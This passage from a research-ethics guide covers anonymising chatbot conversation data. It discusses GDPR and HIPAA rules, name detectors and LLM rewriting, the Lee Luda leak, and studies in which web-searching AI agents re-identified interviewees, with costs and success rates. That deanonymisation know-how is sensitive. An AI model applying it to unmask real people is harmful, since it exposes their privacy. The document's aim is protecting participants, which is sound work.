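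The Court held that an opinion relates to the person who expresses it, so a comment is information about its author whatever its topic. It also held that coded data are not automatically personal for everyone who holds them. If Deloitte had no reasonable way to identify who wrote the comments, they could be anonymous for Deloitte while remaining personal for the SRB. The SRB still had to tell commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments, because that duty depended on what the SRB knew when it collected them.

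In the example study, the company should therefore tell its users that researchers will receive their conversations, even if the researchers can't identify anyone. The code would do little to make the data anonymous for the team, since Moira typed her name into the text. The team also can't avoid its duties by giving its annotators edited copies. By the EDPB's reasoning, when someone processes data on another organisation's behalf, whether the data are personal depends on whether that organisation can identify people. If the team keeps the originals, the edited copies may remain personal data while annotators rate them. Public release requires a broader assessment, because a journalist or a neighbour could read the files.

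### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the change, data would not be personal for an organisation merely because somebody else could identify the person. The proposal resembles one part of the SRB ruling, but regulators thought it went much further. EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged legislators to reject it, arguing that it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

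The member states' governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, also rejected it. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the existing definition and adds text on pseudonymisation, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The new text would also clarify when someone is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). An earlier Council working paper suggested moving part of Recital 26 into the binding articles and having the EDPB issue an opinion on when coding data is enough to prevent others from identifying people.

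The European Parliament had not agreed its own position by late October, and negotiations can't begin until it does. The existing definition therefore still applies in December 2026, and a team should not design a study around the Commission's version.

### The American list

Under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a hospital can treat records as de-identified after removing 18 kinds of identifier, provided it doesn't know that what remains could identify someone. The identifiers include names, phone numbers, email and IP addresses, account numbers, photographs of faces, most places smaller than a state, all parts of a date except the year, and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The list also covers identifiers of a patient's relatives, employers and household members, which suits conversations well because people often mention others. Alternatively,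 a statistical expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small.

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, describes the purpose of de-identification as "legal rather than technical", as HIPAA illustrates. Under HIPAA, a hospital can work through a list of identifiers and document that it has finished, whereas a European researcher has to judge whether other people might identify someone from the data. HIPAA binds health providers, insurers and the firms that work for them, but not most chatbot companies, even when their users describe illnesses. Researchers it does not cover still use its list as a starting point.

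The table shows what the rules would mean if the team removed only the names and the email address from Moira's conversation.

| Rule | What it depends on | Result for the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Whether anyone with access has a reasonably likely way to identify her or Callum | Personal data, because the town and her job lead to one person |
| US Common Rule | Whether the investigator could readily find out who she is | Probably identifiable, for the same reason |
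| HIPAA list, if it applied | Whether the 18 kinds of identifier are gone | Not de-identified, because the town and the date remain |

If the team also removed the town and the date, the conversation might seem to comply on a quick reading of the HIPAA list. But it would still mention the harbour accident, which a local newspaper may well have reported.

### Start with the people who might look

The team first writes a list of who might identify someone in the data and what information they could use. For the example study, the list should include an annotator who knows Moira, a neighbour who reads the published file, a journalist, and a stranger who gives the text to an AI agent that can search the web. The neighbour needs very little information, while the agent needs a detail that appears online. A team that considers only strangers will remove the email address but leave the mention of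 the midwife, which a neighbour might recognise.

The next step is to drop all the data the study doesn't need. A chat log may arrive with an account number, an IP address, browser details, an estimated location and the time of each message. To score the chatbot, the team needs only the text and the model version. It can replace the exact time with the quarter of the year, although a model version that was available for only six weeks will narrow the date to those weeks.

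Without account numbers, the team cannot tell whether 2,000 conversations came from 2,000 people or from 300. The simplest solution is to ask the company to choose one conversation per user before sharing the data. That also removes the risk that a name in one conversation will expose the same user's other conversations.

Many teams instead keep a hash of the IP address, a version scrambled by a standard formula. As with a scrambled Prolific ID, someone can run candidate values through the same formula and look for a match, and the older, still common address format has only about 4.3 billion to try. Mixing in a secret value prevents this, but the resulting code still links one person's conversations. A team that doesn't need this link should delete the field.

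### Finding names and addresses

Pattern-matching rules work well for identifiers with a fixed format, such as phone and card numbers, and find nearly all email addresses. Detecting names requires a model trained to recognise them from context. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines both methods.

Suppose the tool finds Moira's email address, both mentions of her name and the three mentions of "Callum", but misses "cal" twice because the word is short and has no capital letter. The team can reduce such errors by running two different detectors and removing whatever either one finds. It can also search each conversation again for variants of any name already found there. These steps also remove more harmless words, such as "Rose" in a question about gardening, but at this stage that is usually a smaller mistake than leaving personal data in.

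Replacements should be consistent. If every name becomes [NAME], a reader can't tell whether the person who drinks is also the one turning 40. Using [WRITER] and [BROTHER] throughout preserves the meaning and has little effect on the ratings. Teams can also use realistic false names. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Carrell et al., 2013) found with medical records that these make any real names left in the text harder to spot, since a reader can't tell which are which. But a false name might belong to a real person in a similar situation, so the team should tell readers that the names are invented.

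### Generalising, replacing and rewriting

Moira's conversation still contains quasi-identifiers. The team can delete each one, generalise it or replace it with something equivalent. "The clinic in Inverlarig" can become "a clinic in a small town", and "the only midwife" can become "a health worker". The accident at the harbour can become "a road accident", but the team can't delete it because it shows how serious the drinking is. "His 40th birthday on 14 June" can become "a family birthday".

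The bottle of vodka a day and the shaking have to stay exactly as they are, because without them an annotator would not know why the chatbot's advice was dangerous. It is sensible to mark such details before editing, especially if a model does the editing, because models tend to make unusual details vaguer. If "he shakes in the mornings" became "he feels unwell", the advice would seem much less dangerous than it was.

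The team must also edit both sides of the conversation. If it generalises the clinic's name in Moira's message but leaves it in the chatbot's draft letter, readers can still identify the clinic, and the edit does not protect her.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) compares current ways of automating the removal of personal data. A team can ask a language model to rewrite the text without identifying details. A more careful method, by Staab and colleagues, uses one model call to guess eight facts about the writer, such as age, occupation and location, and another to rewrite the text to prevent correct guesses. The two steps repeat until the guessing fails or the process reaches a limit.

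Li and colleagues' own method, AURA, adds steps before and after that cycle. A model with web search first looks in the original for unusual details, beyond the standard eight, that could identify the person. The guess-and-rewrite cycle then runs with the longer list. A program compares the result with the original and replaces the passages that changed with blanks. Another model proposes several ways to fill the blanks, leaving the rest of the original wording unchanged. The program chooses the version that leaks the least personal information, using lost information mainly to break ties.

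Li and colleagues measured usefulness by counting how many combinations of facts about a speaker and facts about what the speaker said survived in 53 interview transcripts. AURA kept between 72.0% and 76.1% of them. It kept 6.4 percentage points more than the guess-and-rewrite method when both used the same list of attributes and the same model. A researcher would therefore lose roughly a quarter of these combinations, which matters a great deal in a study of how occupation affects attitudes to AI but less for a single rating of the chatbot's advice.

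Removing names alone left many of the speakers identifiable. However, these transcripts were hard to anonymise, since Li and colleagues kept only those that an AI agent had already linked to particular people. Long interviews about someone's work also differ from most chats, so the percentages may not apply to other conversations.

Some methods offer a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any single piece of data can affect the result. For text, these methods usually replace words at random, with a setting that controls how much the text changes. Strong privacy settings make long passages hard to read. Replacements can also change the meaning, so an annotator's rating of the conversation would be useless if "vodka" became "water", even though the guarantee still held.

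Using a commercial model to rewrite conversations also discloses the raw text to another company. Li and colleagues found that models small enough for a laboratory to run itself kept as much information as a commercial one. But in their experiment an outside service hosted those models, and a model with web search had already read the originals. A search agent may put Moira's details into a search engine. A team that can't accept this should use local models without web access and expect to miss some unusual details.

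### Reading by hand

Someone who has not worked on the conversation should then read it and consider who might recognise it. In Moira's case, the reader finds both mentions of "cal", which no program had caught. The reader may also notice "since the fish plant closed in March" and change it to "since he lost his job".

Reading all 2,000 conversations takes 100 hours at three minutes each. A team that can't spend that long could read every conversation the detectors flagged, every long one, and a random sample of the others. The reader sees the worst of the material and needs the same protections as the annotators.

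| Step | What goes from Moira's conversation | What researchers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping fields | Account number, IP address, browser details, location, exact time | Studies of returning users and of time of day |
| Detecting names and addresses | Email address, her name twice, "Callum" three times | Almost nothing |
| Generalising and rewriting | The town, her exact job, the harbour, the birthday date | Any study of midwives or of remote places |
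| Reading by hand | "cal" twice, the fish plant | The link between the plant's closure and the drinking |

A reader of the final version learns that a health worker in a small town has a brother who has had a road accident, drinks a bottle of vodka a day and shakes in the mornings. She didn't want to ask the local doctor, and the chatbot advised that he stop drinking at once, at home. These details are enough to rate the advice. Moira's closest colleagues might still recognise her, which is a reason to be cautious about putting even the anonymised text online.

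The team should check that editing out personal data has not changed the ratings. Two of its members could each rate 50 conversations, half in the original and half edited, and two more raters could then rate the same conversations with the versions swapped. If the edited versions score consistently higher, the editing has removed evidence of the chatbot's mistakes.

### Recall, and what one missed name does

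Recall is the share of the identifiers present that the procedure removed:

recall = identifiers removed ÷ (identifiers removed + identifiers missed)

Precision, the share of removals that were necessary, falls when a program removes text it should have kept. A program that deleted every word would have perfect recall but very low precision.

In Moira's conversation, the detector removed six of the eight mentions of names and addresses, a recall of 75%. This measure is too generous because the two remaining mentions of "cal" still name the brother. The detector fully removed two of the three personal items (her name, her email address and his name), or 67%.

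This difference grows when names are repeated. Suppose a detector catches each mention of a name 95% of the time, and each of the 20 full names in the example study occurs five times. If the errors were independent, the chance of catching all five mentions of a name would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so four or five of the 20 names would still be visible somewhere. In practice, a tool that misses an unusual name once tends to miss it every time, so fewer people are exposed, but more mentions of each remain.

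Failing to remove a name does far more damage than failing to remove a town, because the name connects everything else in the conversation to a person. Removing Moira's address, employer and birthday arrangements does little to protect her if the file still contains her signature. If a code links her conversations, the signature also identifies her in the others.

*The Text Anonymization Benchmark* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) builds this idea into its scoring. Its annotators read 1,268 English-language judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and marked whatever could reveal a particular person's identity. They also separated direct identifiers from quasi-identifiers and linked different mentions of the same thing. A tool gets credit for protecting an item only if it masks every mention of it. Another score penalises unnecessary masking, more heavily when the masked word is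 informative than when it is predictable.

TAB is a good test of whether a detector works at all, but a poor guide to how it will perform on chats. Its court judgments are written in full sentences with capital letters and do not refer to people by lowercase nicknames such as "cal". The benchmark is also better suited to tools that mask passages than to tools that rewrite them, because a rewritten text no longer lines up with the marked original.

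A team therefore needs to measure recall on its own data, but a random sample may contain too few names to do this. If one conversation in 100 contains a full name, a sample of 200 will contain about two. The team can instead plant invented names in copies of real conversations, including misspelled and lower-case ones, and count how many the detector removes. If the detector removes all 300 planted names, for example, the team can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of names like those. The hand-read sample is still necessary because users will write names in ways that nobody thought to plant.

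### Lee Luda

The best-known failure in this area involved both poor data cleaning and poor consent. In December 2020 the South Korean company Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a Facebook Messenger chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, which attracted about 750,000 users in three weeks. The company withdrew it in January 2021, after it made abusive remarks about minorities and users noticed what looked like real people's names and addresses in its replies.

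Scatter Lab had built the chatbot from private conversations on KakaoTalk, Korea's main messaging service. People had uploaded them to the company's earlier apps, including Science of Love, which analysed couples' messages for signs of affection. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that the company had trained the model on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. The chatbot also chose its replies from a collection of about 100 million messages by women in their twenties, so it could send a stranger a sentence that a woman had written to her boyfriend.

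The earlier apps' privacy policies mentioned the development of new services. The commission decided that this was not adequate consent, because people who wanted an analysis of a relationship could not have expected their messages to become a chatbot's replies. Every uploaded conversation also had another participant, who may never have used the app. In April 2021 the commission imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, about $93,000 at the time, for the lack of adequate consent and other violations, including collecting children's data without their parents' consent. This was about 15 US cents for each person whose messages the company had used.

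### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

The two most widely used public collections of chatbot conversations had a better basis, because their users knew from the start that they were talking to a research service. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, through a public web page. Users first had to accept a notice asking for consent to collect and share their conversations and technical request data, and then confirm their choice. The first version contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and the collection has since grown to several million.

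*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected between April and August 2023 from about 210,000 IP addresses. Users reached the models through a demonstration page and Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. They consented by accepting the site's terms of use, which allowed the researchers to release the conversations. Terms that people have to accept before trying a chatbot are easy to click through, so WildChat's separate notice is the better approach. Neither method could obtain the consent of people like Callum.

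Both teams used automated detection to remove personal data, since a million conversations were too many to read. The WildChat team used Presidio with added rules for names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details in several languages. The LMSYS team says it made its best effort to remove personally identifying information, and its text contains placeholders such as NAME_1. Automated detectors miss some names and most stories that could identify someone, and later researchers found that personal details remained in the text.

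The two teams handled metadata differently. LMSYS-Chat-1M includes no IP addresses, not even scrambled ones. Anyone who downloads it must accept a licence that forbids trying to identify people or passing the data on, and must delete the data if asked. The licence is useful, but the EDPB regards contractual promises only as a supplement to technical measures, since people can ignore them.

For each conversation, WildChat includes a hashed IP address, an approximate location and two details that the browser sends, one of which gives the user's language settings. Researchers can therefore study how the same person uses a chatbot over time, which LMSYS-Chat-1M does not allow. Pham and colleagues used the hashed address and the two browser details to group their 172,509 conversations by user, and found 25,357 apparent users with about seven conversations each. If the detectors missed a name in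 one conversation, a reader can link that name to the same user's other conversations.

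## Testing for re-identification and deciding what to release

After the example team edits its 2,000 conversations, it needs to know whether a determined reader could still work out who wrote them. The most direct test is to try to identify the writers. In 2026, several research groups did this on other data with AI agents, which are language models that can search the web and choose what to look up next. Their success rates ranged from about 3% to 67%, so a team has to know what each figure measures before applying it to its own data.

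### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, published transcripts of 1,250 interviews that an AI program had conducted with professionals about how they use AI. The interviewees were 125 scientists, 125 people in creative work and 1,000 people from the general workforce. Anthropic had redacted some identifying details.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, studied interviews with the 125 scientists. The interviewer had asked each of them to describe a recent project from first idea to final output, and 24 of the interviews mentioned published work. An AI agent searched for publications that fitted each description and rated its confidence in each match, which was very high for seven interviews. Li compared those seven with the publications and accepted six of the matches. Some of the publications were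 theses or dissertations, which have a single author, so those matches identified the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

Being identified could hurt these scientists. Some doubted their own technical skills, some criticised colleagues, and some described uses of AI that might break a journal's or university's rules. More of them may become identifiable over time, because some talked about papers that had not yet come out.

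Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested hiding the dataset, at least temporarily, and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and knew not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified in the dataset's description what participants had consented to, but had done nothing further by 8 January 2026.

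This answers the charge that Anthropic published without permission, but it is less convincing on whether participants understood the risk. Anthropic has not disclosed the full consent process, and the script for the general-workforce interviews assured people that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Participants may also find it hard to leave out identifying details, as advised, when the interviewer keeps asking about their project. A scientist's consent does not cover any colleagues they criticised.

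### Larger tests

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran a different agent on 33 of the same scientists, all of whom had talked about past research. The agent offered names for 11 of them, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the nine, because no public list of the interviewees exists.

To test the agent against known answers, Lermen and colleagues collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each person's posts, removed the direct identifiers and asked the agent who the person was. It named 226 correctly (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. These users had chosen to link their accounts to their real names, so they had probably left more clues than people who want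 to stay hidden. In a much harder task, the researchers used a related method to match people's posts in some Reddit film forums with their posts in others. When they set it to be right 99% of the time, it matched only 2.8% of the users.

In *AgentDoxx* (2026), Wen and Li used a model to write 822 fictional interviews based on public facts about real people, so they knew whom each interview described. The five best of their 15 set-ups named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews. Three models that anyone can download did so in 15% to 28% without searching the web, because they had learned about these people in training. Researchers can't rely on an AI company's safeguards to prevent this, since those safeguards may not apply to a model running on someone's own computer.

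Wen and Li then checked how well name removal protects people. They took 143 interviews in which at least one set-up had already identified the person and masked the names with Presidio, the tool that the WildChat team used. At least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Masking changed only 0.42% of the characters, and the clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job title combined with a project and a period of time. Replacing such details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the average success rate from 75.1% to 34.2%. But some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

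The agents also named the wrong people. When the right name appeared in an agent's search results but the agent settled on a different answer, it named a specific person unconnected to the interview 81.6% of the time. Attackers can avoid many such mistakes by ignoring low-confidence guesses. When Wen and Li counted only the answers that the six strongest set-ups were confident about, between 89% and 97% were right.

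Finally, Wen and Li searched for all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviewees. They counted a match when repeated runs kept producing the same person with high confidence, and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. Again, no list of names exists to check these matches against.

### Why the rates differ

| Who the researchers tried to identify | People | Matched | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists who mentioned published work (Li) | 24 | 6 | 25% |
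| All the scientists in the dataset (Li) | 125 | 6 | 4.8% |
| Scientists who discussed past research (Lermen and colleagues) | 33 | 9 | 27% |
| Hacker News users with a public LinkedIn link (Lermen and colleagues) | 338 | 226 | 67% |
| Real people behind fictional interviews, best set-up (Wen and Li) | 822 | 397 | 48% |
| All the real interviewees (Wen and Li) | 1,250 | 43 | 3.4% |

The top two rows describe the same six matches. The rate is 4.8% rather than 25% only because it also counts the 101 scientists Li's agent did not search for. All the high rates come from people who were likely to be findable, since Wen and Li chose people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. Even among them, the confident answers correctly identified about half of the professors but only 6% of the actors, because a professor's publications are easier to search for than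 one of many names in a cast list.

None of these tests used a random sample of ordinary chatbot conversations. The 3.4% rate comes from the closest test, because it covers everyone in a dataset. It is probably too high for most chats, since an interview about work draws out a person's career, while most WildChat conversations are short. At 3.4%, 68 of the example study's 2,000 users would be identifiable, and even at a tenth of that rate, about seven would be.

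The rates can also understate the risk for some people. An agent can name only someone who appears online or in a model's training data. Moira's neighbour in Inverlarig could recognise her even if she appears in neither, because she is the only midwife in town.

### Linking a person's conversations

Someone may be able to tell that two conversations come from the same person without knowing who that person is. Pham and colleagues tested this on WildChat by treating the newest quarter of the conversations as anonymous and using software to compare their text with older conversations from known accounts. The software correctly matched at least one new conversation for up to about 10% of the users who had older ones, compared with at most 1% for random guessing. For people using AI coding assistants, the figure was 50% to 75%, but that test included only about 30 such users.

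These results had a false alarm rate of up to 10% among people who had no older conversations. If an attacker tested 1,000 known users and 1,000 strangers, the software would correctly match about 100 of the known users and wrongly match about 100 of the strangers to somebody else's account. The attacker could not tell from the match alone which group a person was in, but a wrong match still does harm if the attacker believes it.

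Rewriting the text to disguise its style made almost no difference, partly because one match is enough to expose a user with many conversations. Including only one conversation per user prevents linking within the example team's own dataset, but the chatbot company, or anyone with another public collection that includes the same person, could still compare that conversation with the person's others.

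### Guessing traits

Attribute inference means working out a writer's traits, such as age or country, without learning who the writer is. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Zaman and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories from paid, consenting people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model classified 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. A quarter of those messages concerned work or education. Fewer than 2% stated an age or gender, so a filter that detects only such statements will miss most of what people reveal.

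Zaman and Garimella then removed messages in which people explicitly described themselves and had a model infer the traits of 1,057 users from the rest. They scored the results with F1, which combines how often the guesses were right with what share of each group's members the model found, and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common answer.

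The score for country may overstate how much style and topic alone reveal. Brazilians mostly write in Portuguese, and filters of this kind don't change the language of the text. According to the paper's introduction, software removed place names and other named entities, but according to its methods section, the software's output was used only to measure disclosure. If place names stayed in the text, some of the country guesses were easy.

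The model's errors followed stereotypes. It tended to read technical questions as a sign of a man and fluent English as a sign of an American. As a result, it correctly identified only half of the women and about half of the Pakistanis, and put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. An advertiser or employer who relied on such guesses would treat many people according to traits they don't have.

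These users had donated whole histories, often with hundreds of messages, while Moira wrote only four in her conversation. Inferring that an unknown writer is a Nigerian man also leaves millions of candidates. The risk is greater for the example study's annotators, because there are only 40 of them. The team left gender out of the published data, but a model could guess it from the annotators' written comments. The team should therefore publish the scores without the comments.

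### How much the defences help

Li and colleagues tested their rewriting method AURA and several other defences on 53 identifiable interviews from Anthropic's dataset. They then had three agents try to re-identify the interviewees from the edited versions.

| Method | Interviews still identified, of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names with Presidio | 26–40 | 96% |
| One request to a model to rewrite, with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
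| One request to a model to rewrite, with brief instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| Repeated guessing and rewriting | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA with a search for unusual details | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Random word replacement at the strictest privacy setting | 0 | 0% |

Each range runs from the least to the most successful agent. The detailed instructions probably did worse than the brief ones because they also told the model what to preserve. AURA did best among the methods that left usable text, but one agent still identified up to seven people. A team that tested masking with only the weakest agent would have found 26 identifiable people, compared with 40 using the strongest.

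### A test before release

A team can run a similar test on its own edited conversations:

1. Decide in advance what counts as failure. For the example study, one confirmed identification is enough to rule out open release of that conversation and others like it.
2. Ask the ethics office first. The US exemption for secondary research depends on researchers not re-identifying anyone, which is what the test attempts. Li and colleagues and Wen and Li obtained exemptions for their own studies, but another office may decide differently. It may prefer testers from outside the team.
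3. Include people who have agreed to be found. Ten volunteers could each write a chat containing true details about themselves. If the agents can't identify any of the volunteers before editing, the test is too weak for a clean result to mean much.
4. Use at least two or three models from different developers. Send them only edited text, under a contract that prevents the provider from keeping it.
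5. Ask someone to read as a neighbour or colleague would, since a web search cannot reproduce local knowledge.
6. Record how many people the test identified, then delete the names. Nobody should contact the people or publish the matches.

Suppose a program flags 200 conversations that mention a specific job, place, project or event. Testing them with three models at $2 an attempt costs $1,200. The team also tests a random 300 of the other 1,800 conversations, which costs another $1,800. If the models identify nobody in the random sample, the team can be about 95% confident that they would identify fewer than 18 people (1%) in the 1,800 conversations.

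Eighteen is still too many for open release, because even one could bring the dataset under the GDPR. The team would have to test every conversation it wanted to publish, which would cost $12,000 for all 2,000. Even then, a clean result would not rule out re-identification by later agents.

Agents are quickly getting better at re-identifying people, and a file can't be recalled once thousands of people have downloaded it. On the 143 interviews before masking, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) found the right person in 42% of cases with web search, while GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) did so in 95% at its highest reasoning setting.

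### Four ways to release

| Option | Who sees the conversations | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone, permanently | The team cannot undo it |
| Controlled access | Approved researchers who accept limits on use | Somebody has to check applications and enforce the rules |
| Aggregate results | Nobody outside the team; readers get counts and averages | Outsiders cannot check the ratings against the text |
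| No release | Nobody outside the team | Readers have to trust the paper |

Participants' consent allows a team to release dialogues openly but doesn't oblige it to. For *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues had 502 people talk to chatbots, most of which the researchers had designed to draw out personal details. Participants consented to the possible sharing of their anonymised dialogues. The researchers found that addresses were easy to replace but life stories were much harder to anonymise. They give the invented example of an academic who finished a doctorate in one year, won promotion in another, launched a popular online course and then moved into industry. Someone might be able to identify that person by searching LinkedIn, even without a name.

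Zhan and colleagues withheld the dialogues but published their analysis scripts, the questionnaire, the codebooks they used to classify the answers, and instructions for rebuilding the chatbots. Participants had also learned the study's full purpose only at the end, when they could withdraw, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on their initial consent.

Anthropic also had consent, and it published its data. One argument for publishing is that adults may want their views on the record, and a researcher who overrules them can be patronising. A good way to respect that wish is to show people their own transcripts, tell them what agents can now do with such text, and let them decide. Chatbot users whose conversations come from a company's logs have usually had no such chance, so a team handling their data has to be more cautious than Zhan and colleagues were.

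### The ChatGPT logs that a court ordered OpenAI to share

Conversations that nobody plans to publish may still reach outsiders. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence. In November 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes them as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business customers.

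In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI objected that, by the publishers' own admission, more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to their claims about ChatGPT's output. It offered to find and hand over only the relevant ones. Wang found that OpenAI had not shown a risk to users' privacy, given the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting how the parties may use the evidence (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

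The court ordered controlled access to the conversations of users who never agreed to it. The protective order probably protects those users more than the redaction does, since redaction is unlikely to have caught everything in 20 million conversations. The ruling is therefore not evidence that similar logs would be safe to post online.

The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) accuses OpenAI of redacting the logs so heavily that they became "unusable". OpenAI rejects the publishers' accusations and cites the protection of its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). A research team also has to balance privacy against the usefulness of its data, but has no judge to settle the matter.

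A court can also demand a research team's files, so a consent notice should never promise that nobody else will see them. The best protection is to delete the original conversations as soon as the study no longer needs them. In the United States, researchers can get a Certificate of Confidentiality from the NIH, which generally bars them from disclosing identifiable, sensitive research data in legal proceedings without the participant's consent.

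### What reproducibility loses

Withholding conversations makes research harder to check. Because Anthropic's transcripts were public, Li, Lermen and colleagues, and Wen and Li could show that their redaction was weak. Pham and colleagues also relied on public conversations, in WildChat. If Anthropic had published only averages, participants would have been safer, but outsiders would have learned much less about the risk of re-identification.

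Suppose the example team reports that the chatbot served users well in 70% of conversations. If it releases the ratings without the text, readers can recompute the 70% and see how often raters disagreed, but they can't tell whether raters gave high scores to dangerous medical advice because it sounded kind. With the text, another team could check this by rating 100 of the conversations again, which would cost $360 at three ratings per conversation and $1.20 per rating.

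Controlled access works only if somebody answers requests for the data. A graduate student who handles them may leave within a year. The team should therefore use a data repository with staff who do this work, publish the criteria for approval and promise an answer within a fixed time, such as four weeks. Requiring a university post can shut out competent independent researchers, so the repository should also accept applicants who can name someone to take responsibility for their conduct.

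A more restrictive version lets outsiders run an analysis on the data without receiving the text. Wen and Li are designing a service of this kind for AgentDoxx, whose transcripts they have not released. It suits researchers who want to run a new classifier better than those who want to read and judge the conversations themselves.

### The decision for the example study

The example team should not openly release the full set of conversations. Its users did not agree to publication, some of the stories concern relatives, and a clean test on a sample would still allow for up to 18 identifiable people. The ratings carry much less risk, and the annotators agreed to their publication. The team can divide the material like this:

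| Material | Release |
|---|---|
| 6,000 ratings, without comments | Open, with only the annotator details that passed the earlier checks |
| Instructions, analysis code and counts from the re-identification test | Open |
| 50 conversations with no personal content, each read by two people and tested with three models | Open, marked as unrepresentative |
| Edited conversations that passed the test | Controlled access |
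| The 100 explicit conversations, and others that people close to the writer could recognise | One-sentence summaries only |

Moira's conversation belongs in the last row, because her closest colleagues could recognise it even after editing. Its summary could be "The user asks how a relative who drinks heavily can stop, and the chatbot recommends stopping suddenly without medical help." With only a summary, readers have to trust the team's account of the conversation.

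The agreement for the controlled set should forbid researchers from re-identifying people, sharing the text or uploading it to any service that keeps a copy. The repository can repeat the test every year with newer models and withdraw any conversation that fails. If researchers have already downloaded that conversation, there will be few enough of them for the repository to ask each one to delete it.

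All this depends on whether the chatbot company's contract and the ethics office's decision cover onward sharing. European data-protection law may also require a legal basis. If the team cannot get permission, it should publish only the ratings, the instructions, the code and its counts.

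## Using synthetic data in place of people or their conversations

A team that finds 2,000 real conversations too hard to anonymise may instead use a model to write the conversations or to do the rating. Either choice removes some people from the study, but seldom all of them, and who remains depends on which task the model takes over.

### Four uses

| What the model produces | Who may still be a human subject or data subject | Does the study need ethics review? |
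|---|---|---|
| Dialogues it invents | Nobody in the text, but possibly the annotators who rate it | Usually not for the text alone |
| Dialogues it generates from real records | The people in those records | Usually for access to the records; less often for someone who receives only the finished output |
| Labels in place of annotators | The people in the text that it labels, and possibly the annotators who check it | Depends on the text and the check |
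| Answers in place of survey respondents | Any real people whose interviews or answers shape the simulation or test it | Depends on where those answers come from |

If a team has a model write a conversation about a missed train, the speakers are fictional. The team does not interact with a person or obtain private information, so a study of that text alone falls outside the Common Rule. The text also usually contains no personal data.

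If the prompt used to generate synthetic data names a real person, the resulting text is about that person, and European law can treat false statements about someone as personal data. A model may also repeat real details from its training data, as the chatbot Lee Luda did with names and addresses. Annotators who rate invented conversations have the same claim to fair pay as any others, and to honest warnings, because an invented account of an assault can still upset them.

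### Generating from real records, and the medical waivers

Someone has to give real records to a model before it can generate dialogues from them. A team that does this itself obtains and uses the original information, even if the output is harmless. In the United States, the exemption for secondary research may cover the work if the team meets its conditions. In Europe, training a generator on personal data is a use of that data and needs a legal basis.

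Some hospitals and universities have nevertheless dropped ethics review for studies that use synthetic medical data. Researchers produce this data by training a model on patients' records and using it to generate a dataset with the same statistical properties. Slashdot's *AI-generated Medical Data Can Sidestep Usual Ethics Review, Universities Say* (2025) reproduces the opening of a *Nature* news report from that September, which names Humanitas Research Hospital in Milan, the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario (CHEO), the Ottawa Hospital and Washington University School of Medicine in St. Louis.

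The institutions gave different reasons. Khaled El Emam, a researcher at CHEO's research institute, cited patients' privacy, easier sharing between hospitals and faster research. CHEO Research Institute's *Synthetic Data* adds that the data do not correspond to real individuals and that the institute assesses the risk of re-identification. Healthcare Innovation's *Washington University Informatics Researchers Describe Value of Synthetic Data* reports that the university's researchers do not need the board's approval for each new study.

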